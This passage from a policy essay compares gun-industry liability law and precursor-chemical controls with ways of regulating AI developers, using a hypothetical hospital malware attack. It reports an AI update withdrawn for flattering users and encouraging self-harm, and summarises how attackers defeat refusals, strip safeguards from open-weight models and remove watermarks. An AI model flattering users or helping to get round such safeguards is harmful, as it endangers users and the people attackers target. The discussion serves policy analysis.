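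In a later New York case, an appeals court let a shooting victim sue because he could trace how the gun reached the shooter. The ruling, quoted in New York Appellate Digest, distinguished *Hamilton* because the defendants had allegedly sold that gun to a straw purchaser, a person who buys for someone else, knowing that the buyer supplied criminals. The state's highest court later dismissed the claim against the Ohio dealer because New York courts had no jurisdiction over him.

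The hospital might be in a similar position to this victim if it had a host's logs, but its position would be closer to Fox's if the attacker used a downloaded model.

### What Congress barred and what it allowed

Other victims and many cities kept suing. Chicago, for example, had sued 22 manufacturers, 12 shops and four distributors in 1998 over the cost of policing gun violence and treating its victims. Congress responded with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) of 2005. The law generally bars suits against gun companies for harm caused by other people's criminal use of guns, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025) explains.

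Supporters of PLCAA argued that a single successful suit might destroy the firearms industry. Opponents replied that only 57 of some 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the industry. A later study by Mark Gius, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that PLCAA increased production and sales of handguns but had little effect on those of rifles and shotguns. The handgun result fits Hay and Spier's prediction that liability reduces the quantity sold, but it does not show whether the extra handguns reached criminals.

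PLCAA has six exceptions. Victims can sue:

- a person convicted of transferring a gun knowing that someone would use it in a violent or drug-trafficking crime;
- a seller that entrusted a gun to someone it should have known was dangerous, or whose breach of a safety law counts as negligence in itself;
- a manufacturer or seller that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm;
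- a company that broke a contract or warranty;
- a company whose defective gun caused an injury, unless someone fired it deliberately while committing a crime.

The sixth exception allows the US attorney general to enforce federal gun laws.

The predicate exception, which covers knowing violations of law, has produced most of the important litigation. A victim has to identify a law that the company broke and show that the violation helped cause the shooting. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, a guide for plaintiffs' lawyers, quotes a November 2025 Connecticut ruling that the law need not itself give victims a right to sue. If Congress gave AI developers the same protection, the hospital's case would depend heavily on whether legislators had already required particular safeguards.

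### The Sandy Hook settlement

In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut with a Bushmaster rifle that his mother had bought legally. He had killed her before the attack, and he killed himself after it. He could not be prosecuted, but families of nine victims later sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand.

In *Soto v. Bushmaster Firearms International* (2019), Connecticut's Supreme Court rejected most of the families' theories but voted four to three to allow the claim that Remington had marketed the rifle for illegal, offensive violence. The majority held that such marketing could violate the state's unfair trade practices law, and that this law counted as a law on selling or marketing guns even though it covered businesses of all kinds. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Remington's appeal.

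The families settled for $73 million in February 2022. Remington was bankrupt, so its insurers paid. The families knew which rifle the gunman had used, but no jury decided whether the advertising had influenced him, and he was no longer alive to testify about it.

### State laws written for the gun industry

Courts disagree over how general a law can be and qualify for the predicate exception. In *City of New York v. Beretta* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that the state's criminal nuisance law did not qualify. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the federal appeals court for the western states held the same for California laws that merely codified general principles such as negligence and nuisance.

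New York responded in 2021 with a law that expressly covers the gun industry. It forbids companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unlawful or unreasonable conduct, and requires them to have reasonable controls to prevent unlawful sales and use. Victims can sue over violations. The duty to maintain controls resembles management-based regulation, since companies must work out most of the details themselves.

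The gun industry challenged New York's law before anyone had applied it to a particular sale. The federal appeals court upheld the law in July 2025. In a brief to the Supreme Court, NSSF (2026), the industry's trade association, argued that the ruling let states revive the suits Congress had banned by writing the old legal theories into gun statutes. The Supreme Court declined to hear the challenge on 15 June 2026 (News Radio 920 AM & 104.7 FM, *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge To New York Firearms Liability Law*, 2026). The law remains in force, but the Court did not settle which reading of PLCAA is right.

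Congress could still settle the question. The *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Senator Curtis, also from June, would widen PLCAA's immunity by rewriting its definitions and require courts to dismiss pending cases that fell within it.

### Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson

Mexico sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor in 2021, arguing that they had knowingly helped dealers sell guns illegally to traffickers who supplied drug cartels. A federal appeals court allowed the suit under the predicate exception, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* on 5 June 2025.

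The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025) reproduces much of Justice Kagan's opinion. She accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers, and that manufacturers know this and could do more to find the culprits. But, as in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, that knowledge did not make them accomplices. Mexico had not named the dealers or identified particular illegal sales. It also had not explained how the manufacturers, which sold to independent distributors rather than to dealers, would know which dealers were responsible.

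Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with a mail-order pharmacy convicted in *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It offered him discounts on his largest orders even though federal officials had warned that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it.

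A host that saw one account repeatedly request malware would know more about that account than the gun manufacturers knew about their dealers. But it would resemble the pharmacy only if it also gave the account special discounts or helped it avoid the filters.

The ruling does not protect gun companies from every suit, as Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* emphasises. Justice Jackson wrote separately that Congress had meant legislators, not courts, to decide the industry's duties, so victims needed to allege a violation of a particular statute. Justice Thomas suggested that victims might also need an earlier court finding that the company had broken the law. This requirement would make the exception much harder to use, because victims would have to wait for somebody else to win a case first.

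### Whether pressure on dealers reduces diversion

In 1998 and 1999, police in Chicago, Detroit and Gary, Indiana, sent undercover officers to gun shops to pose as straw purchasers and their customers. The cities then sued dealers who had made the sales. Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues counted guns that police recovered from crimes within a year of retail sale, before and after the stings, and compared the trends with those in other cities (*Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals*, 2006).

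After the stings, the supply of new guns to criminals in Chicago fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). Detroit saw a gradual decline and Gary no significant change. The comparison cities showed no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit. Illinois's Supreme Court rejected Chicago's suit in 2004, so if the campaign caused the decline there, it did so through exposure and the threat of liability, without the city ever winning damages.

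The study cannot separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the stings or the publicity. It also measured new guns rather than shootings, and some criminals may have switched to older weapons. The result in Gary is a reason not to expect a 46% reduction everywhere.

In 1999, after publicity about how many crime guns the ATF had traced to it, a Milwaukee-area shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns known as "Saturday night specials". Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006), in *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals*, found that the number of the shop's guns reaching criminals soon after sale fell by 76%. The number of new crime guns in Milwaukee as a whole fell by 44%, so other shops did not fully replace the lost supply.

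The improvement ended after 2003, when Congress began restricting the release of the trace data that had produced the bad publicity. A 2012 study by Webster and colleagues found that the diversion of guns from the shop then rose by 203%. In 2015 a jury ordered the shop, by then known as Badger Guns, to pay nearly $6 million to two police officers whom a teenager had shot with a gun from a straw purchase. The officers could sue despite PLCAA because they knew where the gun came from and could show that the shop had ignored signs of an illegal sale.

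*Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking* (Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli, 2009) compared 54 cities. Strong state oversight, which required dealers to have a state or local licence, keep records, report thefts and undergo regular inspections, was associated with 64% less diversion of guns by dealers within the state. But the study compared places at one time, and states with strict oversight may differ in other ways that affect trafficking. Strict states may still receive guns from elsewhere. In the *Hamilton* trial, an expert estimated that 85% to 90% of New York's crime guns came from other states.

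The New York judges objected that nobody had shown better sales practices would help. These studies provide some of that evidence. They support putting pressure on dealers who deal directly with suspicious buyers more than they support making manufacturers pay for every shooting. The closest AI equivalent of such a dealer is a reseller that ignores obvious abuse, or a host that keeps providing service despite it.

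### Serial numbers and ghost guns

The dealer studies were possible because the ATF could trace guns. The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires manufacturers to mark each gun with a serial number, and manufacturers and dealers to keep sales records. When police recover a gun, the ATF can use its serial number to ask the manufacturer which distributor bought the gun, the distributor which dealer bought it, and the dealer who the first retail buyer was. The trace may stop there if that buyer later sold the gun privately or a thief took it. A serial number therefore identifies the maker much more reliably than the shooter.

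Companies later avoided these records by selling kits of parts that customers could assemble into guns at home. They argued that a kit was not yet a firearm and so needed no serial number, background check or sales record. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), police submitted about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The government told the Court that attempts to trace their owners had almost always failed.

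In 2022 the ATF issued a rule that treated kits as firearms if buyers could readily turn them into working guns. It did the same for unfinished frames and receivers, the parts that house the firing mechanism. Sellers therefore had to get licences, run background checks on buyers, keep records and mark the products with serial numbers. Manufacturers and hobbyists argued that the Gun Control Act of 1968 could not cover any such kit or unfinished part.

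The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two in March 2025. Justice Gorsuch's opinion cited Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit, which contained everything needed for a pistol and took about 20 minutes to assemble with common tools. The Court held that the law covered at least some kits and unfinished parts, but did not decide how incomplete a product must be to fall outside it. The rule itself excludes raw material such as an unmachined block of metal.

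The ruling allowed the ATF to make guns traceable again from the point of manufacture, before they could reach a criminal. It could not add serial numbers to guns that people had already built, and someone with a 3D printer can still make parts without buying a kit. The ATF's count of suspected ghost guns recovered by police kept rising after the rule took effect, to more than 27,000 in 2023. That is weak evidence that the rule failed, because many of the guns may have come from older kits and police had become better at recognising ghost guns.

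Traceability also helps police more than it helps victims. Congress has largely kept the ATF's trace data out of civil lawsuits, and legislators who want to change the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA) have proposed lifting that restriction too. A law requiring AI hosts to keep logs would likewise help police more than victims if only the authorities could see them.

### Marks on cartridge cases

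Serial numbers are little use when police cannot find the gun, as in Fox's case. Microstamping is meant to solve this problem. A manufacturer engraves a tiny code on the firing pin or another internal part, and the gun stamps the code on each cartridge case it fires. If the pistol used against Fox had done this, police might have been able to identify its manufacturer and first buyer from the cartridge case left at the scene.

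A team at the University of California, Davis, reported in 2008 that microstamping was feasible but did not work equally well with every gun and type of ammunition. A shooter can also file off the code, replace the firing pin or pick up the spent cases. Revolvers do not eject their cases automatically, so a shooter who uses one may leave no cases behind.

In 2007 California passed a law requiring microstamping on new models of semi-automatic pistol, and it took effect in 2013. Manufacturers did not produce compliant pistols but kept selling older approved models, and the state approved no new ones for about a decade. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a claim that compliance was impossible could not invalidate the law, and a federal judge blocked the requirement in 2023 on Second Amendment grounds. Because manufacturers did not produce compliant pistols, nobody has good evidence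 of how many crimes microstamping would help to solve.

New York and Maryland tried collecting fired cartridge cases from new handguns instead, so that police could compare them with those found at crime scenes. Both states gave up after the collections produced few useful matches. Laboratory tests of a mark do not show how often investigators will be able to use it.

### What carries over to AI models

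| | Guns | Hosted models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Separate objects with serial numbers | Accounts on a shared service | Unlimited copies |
| Sellers | Licensed dealers | The host, and sometimes resellers | Download sites and anyone with a copy |
| Maker's view of later use | Almost none | Requests and outputs, while logs last | Almost none |

Because guns are physical objects, a dealer that stops selling to traffickers reduces the number of guns they can buy. Cutting off an account or a reseller can likewise reduce criminals' access to a hosted model. But once the weights are public, one copy can supply everybody, so the reductions in Chicago and Milwaukee are weak evidence of what pressure on open-weight distributors would achieve. Developers could place an identifying mark in a model before release, much as manufacturers stamp guns. If the mark survived, it would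 identify the model but not the person using it, because every download would carry the same mark.

Regulators can inspect the licensed dealers who stand between gun manufacturers and criminals. AI resellers generally need no equivalent licence, and the illicit ones work hard to avoid notice. Unlike gun manufacturers, however, a host can work out for itself which resellers account for most of its warnings. The judges in *Hamilton* noted that manufacturers could not identify bad dealers, but that would be a poor defence for a host that can identify bad resellers.

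A host can also refuse an individual request, while a gun works the same way in a robbery as in target practice. The New York judges observed that the problem with the guns was that they worked too well. An AI developer could say the same of a model that writes good malware, but a jury could reasonably ask why the model did not refuse. The argument against the developer is weaker for open-weight models, since an attacker may have removed the refusals.

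The Second Amendment protects a right to keep and bear arms, and preserving access to guns was one of PLCAA's stated purposes. There is no established constitutional right to use an AI model. Developers may argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output as speech, but the trial court in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case. Legislators could still grant developers immunity without a constitutional reason, as Illinois's SB 3444 would under certain conditions.

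## Requiring specific safeguards and user identification

Under a design mandate, legislators or a regulator choose a feature that every covered AI model must have. An inspector checks for it, and a developer that has left it out pays a fine even if nobody has misused the model. Enforcement doesn't depend on finding a victim or tracing the product, whereas people hurt with a gun can sue its maker only after the shooting and usually have to show where the gun came from.

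Suppose the law requires hosts to screen requests for malware. An inspector can open an ordinary account, send a few hundred test requests and count how many the host blocks. The regulator can require hosts to pass this test before launching a model, or run spot checks afterwards. If the model is open-weight, the inspector can download and test it. The law has to set a minimum standard for screening, because otherwise a host could comply by installing a useless filter.

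### Safeguards in and around the model

Whether a required feature would have protected the hospital depends on how the attacker got the model.

| Required feature | Hosted model, false name | Hosted model, through a reseller | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | Helps, but persistent attackers often get round it | Same | Attacker can undo it |
| Filters on requests and answers | Help, and repeated alerts can lead the host to close the account | Help, but closing the account also cuts off other customers | Attacker can leave them out |
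| Removing dangerous training material | Helps if the knowledge is separable, which is doubtful for malware | Same | Same, and lasts longer than other safeguards |
| Resistance to later modification | Matters only if the host lets customers retrain the model | Same | Adds some cost, so far not much |
| Staged release | Delays the attacker | Delays him unless the reseller has early access | Delays him until the developer publishes the weights |
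| Security of the weights | Keeps the model behind the host's controls | Same | No effect after publication |

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block anything that looks dangerous. Both help against an attacker who uses a hosted model, but neither is reliable. In a November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues reviewed developers' own results for prompt-injection attacks, which use specially written inputs to get past a model's safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, a single try would succeed about 7% of the time, so a developer could truthfully say either that the model blocks 93% of attempts or that it fails half the time when attackers get ten tries. A regulator would therefore have to specify the number of tries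 in the rule. The figures cover models released up to July 2025, and success rates had been falling.

Stricter refusals also deprive legitimate users of help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The request could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code or from someone who plans to attack it. If the law required models to refuse such requests, a hospital's security staff would lose the same help as someone attacking the hospital.

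Neither safeguard delays an attacker for long once he has the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can easily disable filters supplied with an open-weight model, and that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. People have already made thousands of text models with the safeguards disabled. Tse and colleagues note that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else, so the hospital's attacker may not need the skill to do this himself. They still see some value in supplying filters, which prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

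### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead remove dangerous material before training, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A program first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats, and almost 92% of the documents passed without further review. In the stricter version, they discarded the rest. In the milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

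The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did badly on these questions but as well as before on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training, the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the model's parameters) and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after training lasted.

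O'Brien and colleagues' study of training-data filtering is the strongest published evidence that a safeguard can keep working after someone downloads a model, but it has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The models were also small by current standards. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that an attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, was ineffective. They do not know whether larger models would need more extensive filtering.

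In the hospital's case, the main problem with filtering training data is the subject matter. A developer can remove most virology from a model's training data and still sell the model as a programming assistant. It cannot easily remove what an attacker needs to know about software, because defenders and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills without damaging defensive ones. A law requiring filtered training data would therefore be easier to justify for biological weapons than for malware.

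### Resistance, staged release and security

Some developers try to make a finished model resist modification. Researchers who propose methods for this often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, even the best methods last only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. A regulator that relied on developers' own results would therefore overestimate the protection, and would do better to use independent testers. Even a method that lasted thousands of steps might not deter attackers, because running a few thousand can take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers may struggle most to find suitable training material, but nobody has established how much that slows them down.

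Under staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted users first and widens it gradually. Z.AI did this in 2026 with GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI rated the best open-weight model for cyber skills. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered hosted access more widely, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

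The early stages of a release are valuable because the developer can still withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Staged release also lets defenders use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download it, but the hospital benefits only if it makes the repairs in time.

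A mandate to secure the weights applies to developers that want to keep them private or have not yet published them. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run it without filters or logs. The hospital would then be in the same position as after an open release, except that the stolen model might be more capable. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. They expect some improvements, such as securing hardware supply chains, to take years. This duty is comparatively easy to enforce because an inspector can check who has access to the weights and can hire people to try to steal them.

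Open-weight developers have reported few of these measures voluntarily. Casper and colleagues read the technical documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing data with safety in mind, but only one gave the subject more than a paragraph, and some of these accounts concerned later safety training rather than the filtering of training data. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after someone had modified it for harmful purposes. No developer mentioned training the model to resist modification, releasing it in stages or marking it so that it could be recognised later. A developer may do more than it documents, and practice has changed since then. The documentation for Z.AI's earlier model GLM-4.5, one of the ten, mentioned none of the measures. Still, a mandate would probably require most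 of these developers to do something new.

### Checking who the user is

Other features would make misusers easier to find. One is identity verification, which OpenAI already uses in a voluntary programme. Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives people who verify their identity more help with security work. In an example OpenAI published, a user asked for code to exploit a known flaw in widely used web software. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused and offered to write a tool for detecting the flaw instead, while the version for verified users wrote code demonstrating the exploit. Verification thus lets a host help some users with requests that it would otherwise have to refuse to everyone to stop a few misusers.

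In April OpenAI announced that it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Only Red gives access to the most permissive models. Since 1 October 2026, individuals have also needed a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that holds a sign-in credential nobody can copy, according to OpenAI's support pages.

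The security key stops someone who has stolen only a verified user's password. It would not stop an attacker who passed the identity check with another person's documents and then registered his own key. An attacker can also avoid the check by opening an ordinary account and using the standard model. The programme limits what he can get from the model, but he remains anonymous. Identifying him would require a law that mandates verification for every account, or at least for every model that can write serious malware.

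Resellers also weaken the check, because a reseller can verify himself, or pay someone else to do it, and then pass on his customers' requests. The host then knows the reseller's name but not the attacker's. For GPT-6 Cyber, one of its most permissive models, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. That makes a stolen access code much less useful, but a dishonest customer can still forward other people's requests from a registered address. OpenAI also warns that it may limit access to such models through third-party platforms, because it can see less of who is using them and why. Legislators could require resellers to check their own customers, as some countries require of shops that sell explosive precursors. Criminal resellers would ignore the rule, but a host could no longer excuse knowingly supplying them.

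Identity checks are least effective for models that people can download. Tse and colleagues suggest that websites distributing open-weight models could check who downloads them. This might discourage casual misuse, but one verified person can share a copy with thousands of people who were never checked.

### Keeping logs

A duty to keep logs would preserve the hospital's best evidence if the attacker used a hosted model under a false name. It would help less if he went through a reseller, and not at all if he downloaded the model. The duty need not specify a technology, and an inspector can test compliance by asking for a sample. The main choice is how long the host must keep the logs. If it deletes requests after 30 days and the attacker waits two months before using the malware, investigators will have no requests to match with it.

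Some business customers arrange for a host to retain none of their data, often because it is confidential. A logging mandate would have to override or exempt these arrangements, and an attacker would look for the exemption. OpenAI restricts what such customers can use. A customer that wants GPT-6 Cyber without ordinary data retention must first set up a separate system called Private Safety Processing.

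### Checking who buys computing power

Someone who downloads a large model may have to rent powerful computers to run it. A company that rents out computing power could therefore check customers whom the developer never sees. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to record who their customers were, how they paid and why they wanted the capacity. But the requirement would have applied only to customers who bought enough computing power to train one of the very large models covered by the bill. Running or modifying a downloaded model takes far less.

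Such checks do not cover smaller models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free software now lets people run compressed models on consumer hardware, without a cloud company. He also describes a smuggling network that used false shipping documents to move at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. This shows that well-funded buyers can evade hardware controls. The hospital's attacker would more likely rent a machine with a stolen card or through an intermediary, which are also ways around identity checks for hosted models. Checks on computing power are therefore most promising for the largest open-weight models, which few people can run at home.

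### Marking what a model produces

A developer can also make a model leave a hidden pattern in its output, such as a slight preference for certain words or small changes to the pixels of an image. Stolen identities and resellers don't affect this pattern, because it identifies the model rather than the user. If it survived in the malware, the hospital could use it to identify which developer to sue.

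A watermark in the model's output often would not survive. Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can remove or forge these watermarks. A forged watermark is worse than none, since the hospital might sue the wrong developer. Code is also probably harder to watermark than prose, because there are fewer ways to write a working program than to write an essay. If the model is hosted, the log is better evidence anyway. A watermark would be most valuable for an open-weight model, which has no log, but the user controls the software that generates the text and can turn watermarking off. Developers can build the watermark into the weights instead, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary modifications, including some made for legitimate reasons, left it undetectable.

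### What honest users lose

Logs of conversations with AI models contain medical worries, legal problems and trade secrets. Requiring hosts to keep them longer and attach them to verified names increases what thieves can steal and governments can demand. Many people also have lawful reasons to remain anonymous. They may be deciding whether to report their employer or planning to leave a violent partner. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad monitoring could become surveillance of legitimate research and ordinary users.

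Identity checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and to anyone under 18. When OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Blue accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of getting it back. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed check or explain it. These problems are tolerable in a voluntary programme, because the people it turns away can still use the standard models. They would be much harder to defend if the law required verification before anyone could use AI.

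The harm done by mandatory identity checks depends on how many users they cover. A check on people who want unusually powerful hacking help affects a small group, many of whom already identify themselves to employers and clients. Checking everyone would catch some additional attackers, mainly careless ones, but the rest would switch to stolen identities or downloaded models. Legislators can also limit the harm by setting a deadline for deleting logs and requiring a court order before anyone outside the company reads them.

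### SB 1047 and the problem of fixed rules

The main criticism of design mandates is that they become outdated quickly and suit only one kind of model. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later, illustrates both problems. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million to train. Most of its duties concerned planning and assessing risk, but one was a design mandate: before training a covered model, the developer had to be able to shut it down completely.

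Open-weight developers feared that early drafts would require them to shut down copies on other people's computers. The final version applied only to models under the developer's control. In the open-weight version of the hospital case, the developer could have complied by switching off its own servers while the attacker's copy went on running. If the duty had covered every copy, nobody could have complied with it after publishing the weights, so it would have amounted to a ban on open release. A host could have stopped the attacker by shutting down the whole model, but that would have cut off every customer when closing one account might have been enough.

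The bill's $100 million threshold became outdated even faster. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused on the most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. Less than four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, according to Bengio and colleagues. R1 reportedly cost a fraction of the usual amount and would probably have fallen below the threshold. The bill did allow a state agency to revise its separate threshold for computing power, but only from 2027.

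Rules that name a technique face the same risk. In 2024, "unlearning", which means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge, looked like a promising safeguard for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have since reversed it with very little further training. If a 2024 law had required unlearning, developers would now have to pay for a safeguard that attackers can undo. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and his co-author Colton Crum favor more flexible rules partly for this reason.

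Defenders of fixed rules reply that such rules are easy to check. An inspector could have tested SB 1047's shutdown requirement by asking for a drill and timing it. Judging whether a developer has managed its risks sensibly takes far more expertise, and a developer with good lawyers can dispute the judgment for years. Clear rules also help small companies, which can find out what they must do without hiring risk specialists. The legislature gave up part of the advantage of fixed rules when it amended the bill shortly before passing it, limiting most civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. If the state must wait for an attack before it can penalize a developer, a mandate loses much of its value against misusers who cannot be traced.

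The reply is more convincing for some features than for others. Duties to keep logs for a year and to control who can copy the weights will still make sense after developers change their filters, but a duty to use a particular training method will become outdated. Even a lasting, easily checked rule may do little to reduce the danger. A developer could have passed every shutdown drill without making the hospital any safer from an attacker who had downloaded the developer's model.

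### Whether restricting open weights would reduce the danger

Since so few safeguards survive a download, a legislature might ban developers from publishing the weights of certain models. Gomes argues that this could make the world less safe. Few countries have the computers to train advanced models, so most countries rely mainly on open weights to have AI that they control. If governments cut off that supply and offer nothing in its place, he expects people to turn to unofficial copies and to foreign providers under weaker rules, where regulators would see less of what they do. He adds that some hosted models carry the risk too, since researchers have also removed the safeguards from those that customers are allowed to retrain.

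Open weights also help defenders. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for weaknesses without sending patients' data to anyone, and outside researchers can examine the model directly. Tse and colleagues also list less dependence on a few closed providers as a benefit.

Gomes supports his prediction with the chip-smuggling case and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner. In the survey, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned. Both are evidence that people evade restrictions, but neither is about criminals looking for a model. His argument about visibility is also weaker for attackers than for ordinary users. Someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model is already invisible to the developer and to regulators, so a restriction cannot hide him further, and if it forced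 him to use a hosted model, he would leave a log.

The argument is stronger when people can already download an equally capable model. A restriction would not remove those copies, and a law in one country does not bind developers in another. Two of the leading open-weight models of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, are Chinese, so an American restriction might deprive American users of American models while the hospital's attacker downloaded a Chinese one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly argues that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one after minimal testing.

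They still see a point in restriction, and propose common standards under which a model's openness depends on how well its developer has shown that the risks are under control. Most models would remain open, and a developer that could not yet show this for a very capable model could give access to vetted researchers instead. This answers much of Gomes's objection, which is to restriction without supervised alternatives. He prefers chips that can verify what is running on them, overseen by an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even if governments agreed on that, the chips already in use would lack the feature.

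A tiered system still needs a way to judge how much danger a release adds. The usual test is marginal risk, meaning the extra risk compared with what people can already get. Bengio and colleagues caution that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly chance of the $200 million hospital attack by a tenth of a percentage point. Each release adds $200,000 to the hospital's expected yearly loss, and each developer can fairly call its contribution minor. Together, the ten releases raise the chance from 1% to 2% and the expected loss from $2 million to $4 million.

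The result also depends on who bears the burden of proof. A regulator that must show a release is dangerous will often fail, because its evidence about downloaded models is so poor. If the developer must instead show that the release is safe, it may fail too, since no current safeguard reliably keeps a determined attacker from using an open-weight model's hacking capabilities. For the most capable models, requiring developers to prove safety would in practice delay release until defenders had fixed the vulnerabilities those models can find, or until someone abroad had released an equivalent.

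## What controls on precursor chemicals achieved

Long before AI, governments were regulating lawful products that criminals need. A precursor is a chemical that someone can turn into something dangerous, such as an illegal drug or a homemade explosive. Most people who buy precursors are farmers, manufacturers or people with a cold, and police may never find the few who use them to make drugs or bombs. Precursor laws therefore put duties on the seller, which an inspector can enforce without catching them.

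Illegal drug producers depend on chemicals diverted from legal trade. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the UN drug treaties, considers the point where legal and illegal trade meet one of the most valuable places to reduce supply, according to a Czech study, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*.

### How the law controls a lawful chemical

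In the United States, the Chemical Diversion and Trafficking Act of 1988 listed chemicals used to make illegal drugs and required their suppliers to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The Act exempted finished medicines, so methamphetamine producers bought those instead. In 1993 Congress narrowed the exemption and required suppliers of the most important chemicals to register with the DEA, which could then shut a supplier down by taking away its registration.

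The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 extended the controls to shops. Shops had to keep certain cold medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, and customers had to show photo identification and sign a logbook. The Act also limited each person's daily and monthly purchases. Buyers could evade the limits by sending several people to several pharmacies, because one shop's logbook did not show what a customer had bought at another. An attacker who divides requests among several AI hosts exploits the same gap.

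The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) controls explosives precursors and has applied since February 2021. It replaced a 2013 regulation that, according to the new regulation, had not adequately kept these chemicals from criminals. Members of the public may not buy the restricted chemicals above set concentrations. A member state can license exceptions for some of these chemicals after considering the applicant's need, criminal record and storage arrangements, and whether a safer product would do. A business customer must show identification and state its trade and intended use, and the seller must judge whether the use fits the trade.

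| | US drug precursors | EU explosives precursors |
|---|---|---|
| Who may buy | Shoppers with identification, up to a daily and monthly limit | Businesses with a plausible need; the public only with a licence, if at all |
| Who may sell | Suppliers registered with the DEA; shops that certify they have trained their staff | Firms that can show an inspector they have trained their staff |
| Sales records | Two years for shops | 18 months |
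| Suspicious orders | Supplier reports to the DEA | Seller or online marketplace reports within 24 hours |

The European regulation lists signs of a suspicious customer, such as being unable to explain what the chemical is for, wanting an unusual combination or insisting on paying a large sum in cash. An AI host can look for similar signs and, unlike a chemical seller, can see what the customer is trying to do with the product. Quantity is a less useful sign for a host, because an attacker may need only one good answer, while a software company may send millions of harmless requests.

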